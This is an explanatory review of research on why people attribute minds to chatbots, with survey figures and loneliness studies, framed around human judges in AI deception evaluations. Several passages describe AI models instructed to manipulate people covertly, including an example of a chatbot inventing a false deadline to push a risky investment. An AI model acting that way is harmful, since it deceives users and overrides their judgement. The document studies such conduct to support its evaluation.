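# Who attributes minds to chatbots and why, and what that means for deception evaluations

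## What it means to attribute a mind to a chatbot, and where human judges enter an evaluation

Mind attribution is a person's judgement that something has mental states, whether or not it has them. Most people make this judgement about other humans and dogs without noticing, but they disagree about chatbots, even when they read the same words. In *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, Lee and Hahn (2024) had 137 Koreans talk to a scripted chatbot named Allen about a stressful episode with another person, then showed them a cartoon in which someone gives Allen a present. Allen wanted a different present, but when the giver asks, Allen says it likes the one it got. Asked why Allen replied that way, one user explained that the chatbot might not want to hurt the giver's feelings, and another that its algorithm made it respond like that. Lee and Hahn counted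 83 people whose explanation involved some thought, feeling or motive of Allen's, and 54 whose explanation did not.

Researchers who test whether AI models can persuade or deceive rely on people like these two users, and mostly report how the group responded as a whole.

The disagreement matters even if neither user is right. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (Kang and Kim, 2026) separates the ontological question of whether a system is conscious from the attributional question of whether, and on what grounds, people say it is. The answers can differ, because the cues that sway people need not be the properties that would make a system conscious on any particular theory. In an earlier survey from the same group, *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025), 123 South Korean adults read the same 99 passages,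 all produced by Claude 3 Opus, and rated how conscious the AI seemed in each. Whether Claude 3 Opus is conscious doesn't depend on who is reading, yet fluent writing raised the scores of one group of readers and lowered those of another. An evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot can mislead people needs to answer only the attributional question, because if attributing a mind to a chatbot makes someone trust its reply, it does so whether or not the chatbot has one.

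### Anthropomorphism, politeness and mistaken identity

Anthropomorphism is the wider habit of ascribing human qualities, mental or not, to something that is not human. A user who calls a chatbot "she" or finds its voice youthful is anthropomorphising, but has not claimed that it thinks or feels. A person can also attribute a mind without anthropomorphising, by crediting an animal or a machine with a mind quite unlike a human one. The literature does not clearly separate the two terms. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, count mental states among the human-like properties that people project, and use "mind perception" for the broader process of attributing mental capacities to anything. A finding about anthropomorphism may therefore be about minds or about something else, and readers can tell which only from the questions the researchers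 asked.

Politeness is even weaker evidence that people attribute a mind to a computer. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people apply social rules to computers, a finding known as "computers are social actors" (CASA). *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes their politeness experiment. Students took a lesson on a computer that afterwards praised its own teaching. Ten of them then rated the lesson on the same machine, and ten on an identical machine in another room. Those who used the same machine rated the lesson higher (5.6 against 4.5 on the index), much as people are kinder to an interviewer who asks about himself. Nass and his collaborator Byron Reeves thought this response was automatic and distinguished it from anthropomorphism, which they took to involve a conscious belief. On their account, a student could be polite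 to the machine and still deny that it had feelings.

It is uncertain whether the finding still holds. Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no difference, with both groups averaging 5.7. She argues that social responses fade as a technology stops being new, but allows that people today may assume the two computers share data and so be polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* counters that the effect should persist for chatbots, because they are still new and give stronger social cues than desktop computers ever did. That expectation is reasonable but not yet demonstrated. In either case, typing "please" and "thank you" doesn't show what a user believes about the chatbot.

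People may also credit a chatbot with a mind because they don't know that it is a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a human and an AI system side by side and then pick the human. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, participants picked it 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Those whom GPT-4.5 fooled presumably credited it with thoughts and feelings, but only because they took it for a person. Kang and colleagues ruled this mistake out by telling their readers from the start that an AI had written the passages. Mind attribution, in the sense that matters here, means seeing a mind in a chatbot while knowing that it is a chatbot.

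### Experience, intelligence and intent

People can attribute some parts of a mind to something without attributing the rest. The standard account of these parts comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a web survey about thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God, the respondent and a "sociable" robot named Kismet. Respondents compared two characters at a time and said which was more capable of, for instance, feeling pain or making plans. The study covered 18 such capacities and collected 2,399 completed surveys. Gray and colleagues averaged each character's ratings for each capacity, then used factor analysis, a method for finding items that rise and fall together, to group the capacities.

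The analysis produced two factors. Hunger, fear and pain loaded strongly on the first, at .97, .93 and .89 (a loading of 1 would mean that the capacity and the factor were perfectly correlated). Self-control, morality and memory loaded strongly on the second, at .97, .93 and .91. Gray and colleagues named the first factor experience, and the name is still used. Experience is the part of an attributed mind that covers feeling, such as pleasure, fear and consciousness. They named the second factor agency, and it covers thinking, such as reasoning, planning and remembering. Intelligence is a plainer word for it, since "agency" in AI usually refers to a program's ability to act on its own.

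People readily attribute intelligence to AI systems without attributing experience to them. Lee and Hahn review earlier research which found that people typically see low to moderate intelligence in AI systems and hardly any experience. Freire and colleagues likewise warn that calling a system competent is not the same as calling it sentient.

Gray and colleagues averaged over respondents before looking for factors, so their two dimensions describe how thirteen characters differ in their average ratings, not how respondents differ from one another. Differences between respondents matter more when the character is always a chatbot. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, think it premature to conclude that people divide mental life into just these two components. Some capacities also load heavily on both dimensions. Consciousness loaded .71 on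 experience and .69 on intelligence, so a survey that asks only whether a chatbot is "conscious" may get answers about feeling from some people and about awareness or cleverness from others.

Intent should be treated as a separate category. It is an aim that a person ascribes to a chatbot, such as wanting to change the user's mind. Planning and desire are the closest of the 18 capacities, but both are general abilities, and a character can be good at planning without planning anything in particular. Someone may believe that a shopping assistant is trying to make him spend more but feels nothing, while someone else may find a companion app warm and sensitive without suspecting it of any aim.

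### Attributions that people do not state, or do not mean

People can attribute a mind without saying so. They can also say so without meaning it.

Explicit attribution is deliberate and conscious, and researchers measure it by asking people. Lee and Hahn's participants rated four statements, such as "I felt that Allen was able to think by itself", on a seven-point scale. Their average rating was 2.9, on the disagreeing side of the neutral 4. Implicit attribution is automatic, and researchers have to infer it, in this case from participants' explanations of the white lie. There, 83 of 137 referred to a mental state. So although participants on average disagreed that Allen had a mind, most explained its behaviour as if it had one.

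That contrast is suggestive, but the cartoon accounts for some of it. The story already includes a present that Allen did not want, so a participant who answers in terms of wants and feelings may just be going along with the story, as people do when they explain why a film character slammed a door.

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls going along in this way "ironic" attribution, or role play. An attribution is sincere if the person would stand by it on reflection when asked. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, is a clear case of sincerity. He sought legal representation for the model and lost his job. Most cases are less clear. Shevlin suspects that many users of companion apps are at least partly playing, and that some could not say themselves whether they mean it. A ticked box on a questionnaire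 does not show whether an attribution is sincere or ironic.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

People who evaluate AI models use the words "persuasion", "manipulation" and "deception" more narrowly than most people do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation gets around the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is a kind of manipulation in which the influencer deliberately causes a false belief.

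One of their experiments, which asked people to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, can illustrate persuasion, manipulation and deception. A chatbot that argues for the risky fund from the fund's actual past returns is persuading. If it adds that the offer closes tonight, when there is no deadline, it is manipulating. If that claim is deliberate, it is also deceiving, because the user now believes in a deadline that does not exist. Pressure can also be manipulative without any falsehood, as it might be if the chatbot made a user feel guilty about her children's future.

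Definitions of manipulation and deception vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines manipulation as influencing someone in pursuit of a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and deception as "systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal". It uses "systematically" where DeepMind uses "deliberately", and whether deception requires intention is still disputed. The report also acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence.

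*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes between process harm, which comes from the influence itself, and outcome harm, which comes from the resulting change in belief or action. Akbulut and colleagues adopt this distinction. Manipulation does process harm because it overrides a person's own judgement, even when she ends up no worse off. Honest persuasion can also cause outcome harm. For example, a user can lose his savings by following accurate advice. DeepMind's two measurements follow this split. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy is how far people's beliefs or actions change as a result.

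### Targets, raters and the average effect

Human judges have two roles in such an evaluation. A target is someone whose beliefs or behaviour the model tries to change. A rater judges whether the model's output is deceptive, manipulative or persuasive.

Akbulut and colleagues used people both as targets and as raters. The targets were 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each stated a view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either held a conversation of at least five exchanges with a model that had a covert goal or, in the comparison group, turned over cards with one-sided information. Afterwards they stated their view again and faced a small decision, such as whether to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment. Crowd-workers, experts and members of the research team labelled manipulative tactics in a set of 499 model replies. The researchers used these labels to check a second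 language model, which then rated every conversation in the public policy experiments. It found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies when the first model was instructed to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when the first model had only the covert goal.

A judge's beliefs about chatbot minds could matter whether the judge is a target or a rater. A target who feels that the chatbot cares about her may give its advice more weight. A rater who thinks the chatbot is trying to make someone feel guilty may be more likely to label a sentence an appeal to guilt than a sad remark. When a language model does the rating, evaluators still check its ratings against those of human raters.

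Studies usually summarize what happened to the targets as an average effect, the mean difference in outcome between people who interacted with the model and people in a comparison group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several of these effects. One entry summarizes experiments on policy issues with 76,977 participants as a shift of 12 percentage points. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome, such as a reversed opinion, between groups, but each ratio also combines many people into one figure.

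Suppose ten people discuss a policy with a chatbot while ten others read a leaflet about it, and all of them rate their support from 0 to 100 before and after. Support rises by 2 points for every leaflet reader and by an average of 12 points for the chatbot users, so the chatbot's average effect relative to the leaflet is 12 − 2 = 10 points. Support could have risen by 12 points for every chatbot user, or by 22 for five of them and 2 for the other five. In the second case, the chatbot's effect relative to the leaflet was 20 points for half of its users and zero for the rest. If the five with the larger increase were also the five who thought the chatbot understood them, mind attribution would look like a moderator, a characteristic of people that makes an effect larger or smaller. With only five people in each group, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

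## How attribution is measured, and how many people do it

To test whether people who see a mind in a chatbot respond to it differently, an evaluator has to measure how much of a mind each person sees in it. Researchers do this in several ways, and the share of people who attribute consciousness to an AI system ranges from one in ten to three in four, depending on the question.

### Questions about AI systems

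The simplest measure is a single rating. For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming recruited 410 American adults through Prolific, a platform where people take part in studies for pay. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). The rating takes seconds, and the results are easy to compare with those of other researchers who have used the same scale.

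These labels define only the two ends of the scale. Someone who picks 30 may mean that there is a 30% chance that ChatGPT is conscious, or that it is certainly conscious but only a little. Reports of an earlier survey with this scale differ on which meaning applies. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* treats the ratings as levels of confidence, while a press release from the University of Waterloo refers to "some degree of consciousness".

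Colombatto and colleagues also used a longer measure, asking participants about each of 20 mental states with questions such as "To what extent do you think ChatGPT is capable of planning?" Ten concerned intelligence, including reasoning, memory and deciding, and ten concerned experience, including fear, guilt and pleasure. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of ratings that account for most of the variation between respondents. A component matching experience accounted for 45% of this variation, and one matching intelligence accounted for 19%. Because everyone rated the same chatbot, these components, unlike Gray and colleagues' two factors, describe how people differ from one another.

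Participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Their consciousness ratings correlated much more strongly with their experience ratings than with their intelligence ratings. A person can therefore pick 1 for consciousness and still think ChatGPT reasons and plans, and a survey with only the consciousness question would not show this.

Researchers at the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, instead ask Americans directly whether any robot or AI that exists today is sentient. Respondents can choose "yes", "no" or "not sure". *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) gives the latest results of the survey, which began in 2021.

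In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked for a probability instead. They told respondents that an AI with subjective experience would perceive and feel things from its own point of view, then asked how likely it was that such systems already existed. This removes the ambiguity of the 1 to 100 rating, because an answer of 30% expresses how sure the respondent is that such systems exist rather than how conscious she thinks they are.

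### General tendencies, and the language of conversations

Researchers usually measure a person's general tendency to see minds in things with the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), which the psychologists Adam Waytz, John Cacioppo and Nicholas Epley published in 2010. Respondents rate from 0 to 10 the extent to which various machines, animals and natural things have a mind of their own, free will, intentions, consciousness or emotions. For example, they rate whether the ocean has consciousness and whether a computer has a mind of its own. The total score is the sum of the 15 ratings.

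That score helps researchers study what kind of person attributes minds, but it doesn't measure what anyone thinks of ChatGPT, which appeared twelve years later. Researchers have since written items of the same form about chatbots. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) includes "To what extent do conversational chatbots have minds of their own?" and similar questions about intentions and emotions, but in that study language models answered them, not people.

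Researchers can also look for attribution in what people write to a chatbot. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reviews three existing tools. The Mind Perception Dictionary counts words about mental life, AnthroScore estimates how far a sentence presents something non-human as human, and HumT scores how humanlike a text's tone is. None of them records who is attributing a mind to whom, so Yan and colleagues built a measure that labels each message separately. A user's message counts if it treats the assistant as having a mind, as "What do you think?" and "I haven't told anyone this" do.

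By this standard, about 34% of user messages attributed a mind to the assistant. Language models wrote all of those messages, playing users with assigned characteristics, so the figure doesn't show how often people do this. The share also ranged from 18% to 53% depending on which model played the user. Two trained coders agreed closely, but the check against human judgement covered only 30 messages, six or seven of which contained an attribution to the assistant. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that what people write need not match what they believe. Asking a chatbot what it thinks may be a habit of speech.

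### How many people say that an AI is conscious

The best-known figure comes from Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming. In the summer of 2023, 67% of the 300 US residents they surveyed chose a number above 1 on the 1 to 100 consciousness rating. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports a somewhat higher result on the same rating from an online panel in Poland. For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) put the Sentience Institute questions to both a nationally representative sample and Prolific users in late 2024.

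| Survey | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | 300 US residents, summer 2023 | Is ChatGPT conscious? (1–100) | 67% above 1 |
| Colombatto and colleagues | 410 US Prolific users, July–August 2024 | Same | 57% above 1; mean 21.5, median 6 |
| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* | 1,736 members of a Polish panel | Same | 74% at least minimal consciousness |
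| Dreksler and colleagues | 825 US adults, May 2024 | Probability that AI systems have subjective experience now | Median 5%, mean 16.3% |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 582 AI researchers, May 2024 | Same | Median 1%, mean 12.5% |
| Pauketat and colleagues | 1,099 US adults, representative, November–December 2024 | Is any existing robot or AI sentient? | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
| Pauketat and colleagues | 1,510 US Prolific users, November–December 2024 | Same | 11% yes, 64% no, 25% not sure |
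| Sentience Institute | 1,344 US adults, representative, November 2026 | Same | 17% yes |

The estimates of two thirds and one in six can both be right because they count different people. Colombatto and Fleming's 67% includes everyone who stopped short of saying that ChatGPT clearly lacks conscious experience, while the 17% includes only people who say that some AI is sentient. Someone who thinks that ChatGPT is almost certainly not conscious might pick 5 on the scale and answer "no" or "not sure" to the sentience question, which would put her in the 67% but not the 17%.

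In the representative sample, 38% chose "not sure", and 55% in all gave an answer other than "no". That is close to the 57% who chose a rating above the lowest point in 2024, but the match is partly coincidence. The 2024 raters came from Prolific, where only 36% gave an answer other than "no" a few months later. Some of the gap between 36% and 57% may come from the wording, since one question used "sentient" and the other "conscious". But the gap also suggests that many people who would answer "no" express a little doubt when given a hundred-point scale.

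Survey results also depend on whether the question names a chatbot. In a supplementary survey the institute ran in 2023, 20% of Americans thought some existing robot or AI was sentient, but only 10% thought ChatGPT was. The others may have been thinking of a humanoid robot or something hidden in a laboratory. So the 17% in the latest survey probably overstates how many people would call a familiar chatbot sentient.

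Results also depend on who is surveyed. The Prolific users were less likely than the representative sample to call any AI sentient, although more of them had talked to one (64% against 29%). Pauketat and colleagues tested whether differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained the gap in mind perception scores between the samples. These differences didn't explain it, and together they predicted that the Prolific users would score higher.

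### One set of ratings, several headlines

Consciousness ratings are heavily skewed. Of the 410 people in the 2024 study, 43% chose 1 and half chose 6 or less, but a minority chose numbers high enough to raise the mean to 21.5. The standard deviation was 27.7.

An invented set of 100 ratings with nearly the same shape can show how much depends on the cut-off. Suppose 43 people choose 1, nine choose 6, twelve choose 10, twelve choose 30, twelve choose 50, eight choose 70 and four choose 100. The median is then 6, the mean 21.4 and the standard deviation 27.7.

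| Rating that counts as attributing consciousness | Share | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 57% | Most people think ChatGPT could be conscious |
| 10 or more | 48% | Nearly half see some consciousness in ChatGPT |
| 30 or more | 36% | Over a third take ChatGPT's consciousness seriously |
| 50 or more | 24% | One in four are at least undecided about ChatGPT |
| Above 50 | 12% | One in eight think ChatGPT is probably conscious |
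| Exactly 100 | 4% | One in 25 are sure that ChatGPT is conscious |

All six headlines describe the same hundred people. An evaluator who divides judges into those who attribute a mind to a chatbot and those who don't must also choose a cutoff. If she counts every answer above 1 as attributing a mind, someone who picked 2 is grouped with someone who picked 100, and any difference in how the two groups respond to the chatbot becomes harder to see.

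Many other sets of ratings would fit the published figures, so the real shares in the table's lower rows could differ from these. But the published mean limits how many participants can have been in the upper half of the scale. The lowest possible rating is 1, and a rating in the upper half, 51 or more, is at least 50 points above that. The mean rating was 20.5 points above the minimum, so at most 20.5 ÷ 50 = 41% of participants can have been in the upper half. Most participants therefore placed ChatGPT nearer to "clearly does not have conscious experiences" than to "clearly has".

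The same arithmetic works for the probabilities that Dreksler and colleagues collected, which are also skewed. The public respondents gave a mean probability of 16.3% that AI systems had subjective experience in 2024, so at most a third of them can have put it at 50% or higher. For the AI researchers, the limit is a quarter.

The lowest cut-off is also the most vulnerable to careless answers. A participant who answers without reading the question will almost always choose a number above 1, the lowest option, so these answers inflate the count.

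People who retell the 67% finding tend to leave out that a rating of 2 out of 100 was enough to be counted, and they make claims that such a count doesn't support. Live Science opened its article by reporting that most people believe language models have conscious experiences "just like humans". In the University of Waterloo press release, Colombatto herself says that for most of the general public "AI consciousness is already a reality". *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review article, cites the survey as evidence that chatbots elicit "high attributions of consciousness". Even *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026), a careful philosophical analysis of what such attributions mean, cites it among surveys in which most participants claimed that ChatGPT was conscious.

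### The trend since ChatGPT

The share of Americans who say some existing AI is sentient has hardly changed in five years. Sentience Institute found 18% in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and 17% in November 2026. It surveyed a new representative sample of 1,099 to 1,344 people in each of five waves, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The true share could have fallen by a few points or risen by one or two, but a large increase is very unlikely.

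The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, according to the Pew Research Center survey described in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

Answers to questions about particular mental states did change for a while. Sentience Institute made 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023 and found significant changes in nine. One was that people saw more mind in existing AIs, including more capacity to think analytically. More people also saw AI as having emotions and feelings in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 Sentience Institute found that this had fallen back to its 2021 level. The rise and fall would fit Heyselaar's suggestion that social responses to a technology fade as it stops being new. Another possible explanation is that people had read more about how chatbots work.

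The 1 to 100 ratings also show no sign that attribution grew. The share of participants who chose 1 was 33% in the summer of 2023 and 43% about a year later. The later study, however, added a task in which participants took advice from ChatGPT. The task is unlikely to have lowered the ratings, since people who did it first rated ChatGPT's consciousness somewhat higher on average than people who gave their ratings first (24.2 against 18.7, a difference that could be due to chance). But Colombatto and colleagues also excluded 82 people who failed attention checks during the task. If some of them would have rated at random, excluding them raised the share who chose 1. The apparent fall from 67% to 57% in the share who chose a number above 1 is therefore weak evidence that attribution declined.

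The flat trend in the Sentience Institute survey can hide changes in opinion. Each wave reached different people, so some Americans may have become convinced that AI is sentient while a similar number stopped thinking so. The question probably also means something different to respondents now. In 2021, respondents thinking about existing AI would have pictured a voice assistant, a warehouse robot or something from a film, while in 2026 they are more likely to picture a chatbot they used that morning. Perhaps people raised their standards for sentience as AI systems became more fluent, or perhaps a fixed minority would say "yes" about whatever AI was newest.

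The trend is evidence against the prediction that people would come to see chatbots as sentient just because there were more and better ones around. However, it covers only the United States. The Polish panel's 74% is a single measurement, so it doesn't show whether attribution in Poland is rising or falling.

### Belief, doubt or a manner of speaking

All these figures depend on what people mean by their answers. Peters lists ten attitudes that someone who says a chatbot is conscious might have. They range from strategic pretence, as when a company tries to attract customers by hinting that its chatbot has feelings, to delusions that wreck a person's life. Most of the attitudes that matter for a survey fall between these extremes.

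A respondent may say that ChatGPT is conscious because this seems to be the expected answer, given how often the media describe chatbots in psychological terms. She may say it to show loyalty to a group, such as a forum for fans of a companion app. Political scientists call this expressive responding, and some use it to explain why some US conservatives told pollsters that Barack Obama was the Antichrist. She may be playing a game of make-believe that she enjoys. She may have decided to treat chatbots as conscious as a precaution, without judging that they are. Or she may believe it, either stubbornly or only until someone gives her a reason to think otherwise.

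Plain doubt is probably the most common attitude in these surveys, though it is not on the list. When Dreksler and colleagues asked members of the public for a probability, the median answer was 5%. More than a third of the representative sample in late 2024 chose "not sure". A rating of 6 out of 100 is also consistent with people thinking that ChatGPT is very unlikely to be conscious without ruling it out.

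Answers at the top of the scale and "yes" answers are harder to interpret. People who rate ChatGPT's consciousness higher also tend to credit it with more fear, pleasure and other feelings, so these answers aren't all random. But people who are playing along, or giving the answers they think the researchers want, could be just as consistent.

Peters points out that studies of consciousness attribution have relied entirely on self-reports, which miss implicit attributions. A user might sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it. Peters suggests using implicit association tests, which measure how quickly people link chatbots with words such as "conscious" or "unaware". These tests could reveal a conflict between what a person says and how she reacts, although reacting quickly to a word is not the same as holding a belief.

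Another of Peters's distinctions suggests a more direct test. People use their beliefs in reasoning and planning, but they may affirm something in a survey without acting on it anywhere else. Researchers could ask participants to rate a chatbot's capacity to suffer, then offer them a small payment to send it abusive messages. Someone who rated that capacity at 90 and took the money without hesitating probably did not mean what the rating suggested. Refusing the money would be weaker evidence that a participant did mean it, because many people dislike being cruel even to a cartoon character.

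## Loneliness, attachment and the wish for company

How much people want company may affect whether they attribute a mind to a chatbot, even when they read the same words from it. Psychologists suspected this link long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In *On seeing human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, who later published the IDAQ, proposed that anthropomorphism depends on how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind, how much a person needs to predict and explain what something does, and how much she wants social contact. Researchers call this the three-factor theory, and most work on lonely people and machines starts from it.

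### What the theory predicts

According to the theory described in the review *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, people use what they know about being a person, and about other people, as a starting point for guessing what goes on inside anything else. The more something looks or behaves like a human, the more easily this knowledge comes to mind and the better it seems to fit. People should therefore see more of a mind in a chatbot that writes "I was worried about you" than in a thermostat, especially if they have no other explanation of how the chatbot produces its words.

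The need to predict and explain what things do is a separate motive for seeing minds in them. A driver who thinks of her car as stubborn can use that idea to anticipate that it won't start on a cold morning. The theory predicts that people will see more of a mind in things that puzzle them, such as a chatbot that gives an unexpected reply, and that people who dislike uncertainty will do so more than others.

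People who lack human contact should be more likely than others to see a mind in a machine, because they want company and something with a mind can provide it. This prediction interests people who worry about companion apps.

These motives may also direct attention to different parts of a mind. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) reports four experiments on how people judge the minds of other human groups. In two of the experiments, Americans answered questions about China and Iran. People who wanted to predict a group's actions paid more attention to its agency, meaning its capacity for things such as planning, than people who wanted to get along with the group. If people judge chatbots in the same way, users who worry about what a chatbot will do next might credit it with planning, while users who want a friend might more readily credit it with feelings.

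### Lonely people, gadgets and gods

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo tested the social part of the theory with Scott Akalis in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008). They asked people whether certain gadgets had a mind of their own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, and then asked the people how lonely they were themselves. Lonelier people attributed more of these qualities to the gadgets.

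That correlation doesn't show that loneliness was the cause, so the researchers also tried to make people feel lonely, according to the University of Chicago's student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon. In one experiment, 99 students filled in a personality questionnaire and received a prediction about their future, supposedly based on their answers. Some were told that they would "end up alone", others that they would have rewarding relationships. The first group then reported stronger belief in supernatural agents. In another experiment, students watched film clips meant to make them feel lonely, frightened or neither, then chose three of 14 traits to describe a pet or another animal they were close to. The lonely group more often chose traits such as "thoughtful" and "sympathetic". Fear had no such effect, so a bad mood alone doesn't explain the result.

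Neither experiment included questions about a machine, although later researchers have cited them as if one did. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, write that people who were told they would end up alone "ascribed more mind to AI agents". Those agents were God and angels, as the review *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* confirms. The 2008 paper's only evidence about machines is the correlation with gadgets. Guingrich and Graziano also mention a more relevant 2013 experiment by Eyssel and Reich, in which people who wrote about a time they had felt lonely anthropomorphised a robot more.

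Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016), in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, repeated the gadget study online with 178 people and again found that lonelier people anthropomorphised more. They also tried to satisfy the need for contact instead of provoking it. Some participants thought of someone they were close to and trusted, listed six of that person's traits, imagined being together and wrote about how it felt. Others did the same for an acquaintance. Everyone then rated four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand when it rings. Those who had thought about someone close saw fewer human traits in the gadgets.

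In this study, attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism more strongly than loneliness did. People with attachment anxiety are preoccupied with closeness and especially sensitive to signs of rejection. Attachment avoidance, another form of insecurity about relationships, didn't predict anthropomorphism. In the Association for Psychological Science press release *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*, Bartz suggests that people anthropomorphise out of an intense need to find sources of support, which anxious people have and avoidant people presumably suppress or lack.

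A much larger replication found little or no link between loneliness and anthropomorphism. In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) asked 885 Americans about gadgets, pets and supernatural beings, following a plan that reviewers had approved before data collection. In *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Chambers (2024), the editor who assessed the study, calls the result a non-replication and notes that later attempts to induce loneliness had also produced mixed results.

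The replication also has weaknesses. In *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*, the replicators acknowledge that many ratings were at the bottom of the scale and that their measures of anthropomorphism correlated poorly with one another. If almost everyone says that an alarm clock feels nothing, lonely people's ratings can't differ much from everyone else's. The replicators also used the original gadgets, which may have seemed less impressive by then, though they point out that critics could equally have objected to new ones. People did anthropomorphise gadgets less when they thought of them as more controllable, which supports the theory's claim about prediction and control.

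Other studies are also inconsistent. Among the 217 adults in *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, lonelier people had a stronger current tendency to anthropomorphise, but people with more social ties had a stronger tendency overall. Hedrih (2023), in *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*, describes three studies in China in which people who felt more connected to others saw robots as more human. Perhaps sociable people have other humans more readily in mind. The theory could accommodate that, but it is hard to refute a theory that can explain more anthropomorphism in both lonely and well-connected people.

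### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano tested the theory on Replika, a chatbot app that people use for company. They recruited 183 people through Prolific and randomly assigned them either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof. Twenty-eight dropped out, leaving 78 in the Replika group and 77 in the word-game group.

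On day 1, before learning which task they would get, participants answered 20 questions about how often they felt lonely, such as "I lack companionship". They also rated how much they wanted or needed support, company and someone to talk to "right now". On days 7, 14 and 21, the Replika group rated the chatbot on 22 items covering consciousness, general human likeness, feelings such as pain and love, and abilities such as planning and remembering.

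Guingrich and Graziano predicted that people who were lonelier or wished more for company would anthropomorphize more. The wish for company had a correlation of 0.40 with the average anthropomorphism score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but loneliness was almost unrelated to it, with a correlation of 0.03.

Because the study had only 78 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 for the wish for company, and from about −0.2 to 0.25 for loneliness. So the study doesn't rule out a weak link with loneliness like those in some of the gadget studies. But the gap between the measured correlations, 0.03 and 0.40, is wider than chance would usually produce.

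Some people in the word-game group attributed mental states to the games, perhaps because they thought of them as opponents, but those who wanted company did so no more than the rest (a correlation of 0.07). So it is unlikely that people who wanted company just gave high ratings to everything.

The study can't show which mental qualities the wish for company leads people to attribute to a chatbot, because Guingrich and Graziano combined all 22 items into one score. Seven of those items were about human likeness, such as whether Replika seemed "fake" or "natural". Someone who wanted company might have credited Replika with love or a good memory, or only found it lifelike.

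### The search through 29 predictors

Guingrich and Graziano had also measured characteristics such as personality, self-esteem, mental health and attitudes to AI on day 1. They searched 29 of these variables for the combination that best predicted how much people anthropomorphised Replika. They first used stepwise regression, which adds or removes predictors for as long as doing so improves the balance between fit and simplicity. This selected 20 predictors, which together explained 75% of the variation in anthropomorphism between participants.

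That figure is almost certainly too high. The model has fewer than four people for each predictor, and a regression fits chance patterns in the data as well as real ones. Twenty columns of random numbers would on average "explain" 20 ÷ 77 = 26% of the variation among 78 people. The 75% is adjusted for this, but the adjustment works only for predictors chosen in advance. The procedure selected these 20 from 29 because they happened to fit the people in this sample.

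Some of the predictors also depend on very few participants. Two of the significant ones were identifying as lesbian and preferring to describe one's own sexual orientation. About seven of the 183 recruits (4%) were gay or lesbian across both groups, so the result for lesbians may reflect the answers of two or three women.

The stricter method was LASSO regression, which penalises the weight a model gives to each predictor and drops weak predictors by shrinking their weights to zero. Guingrich and Graziano cross-validated the model by fitting it to nine tenths of the participants, testing its predictions on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every tenth had been used for testing. Six predictors remained and explained 35% of the variation.

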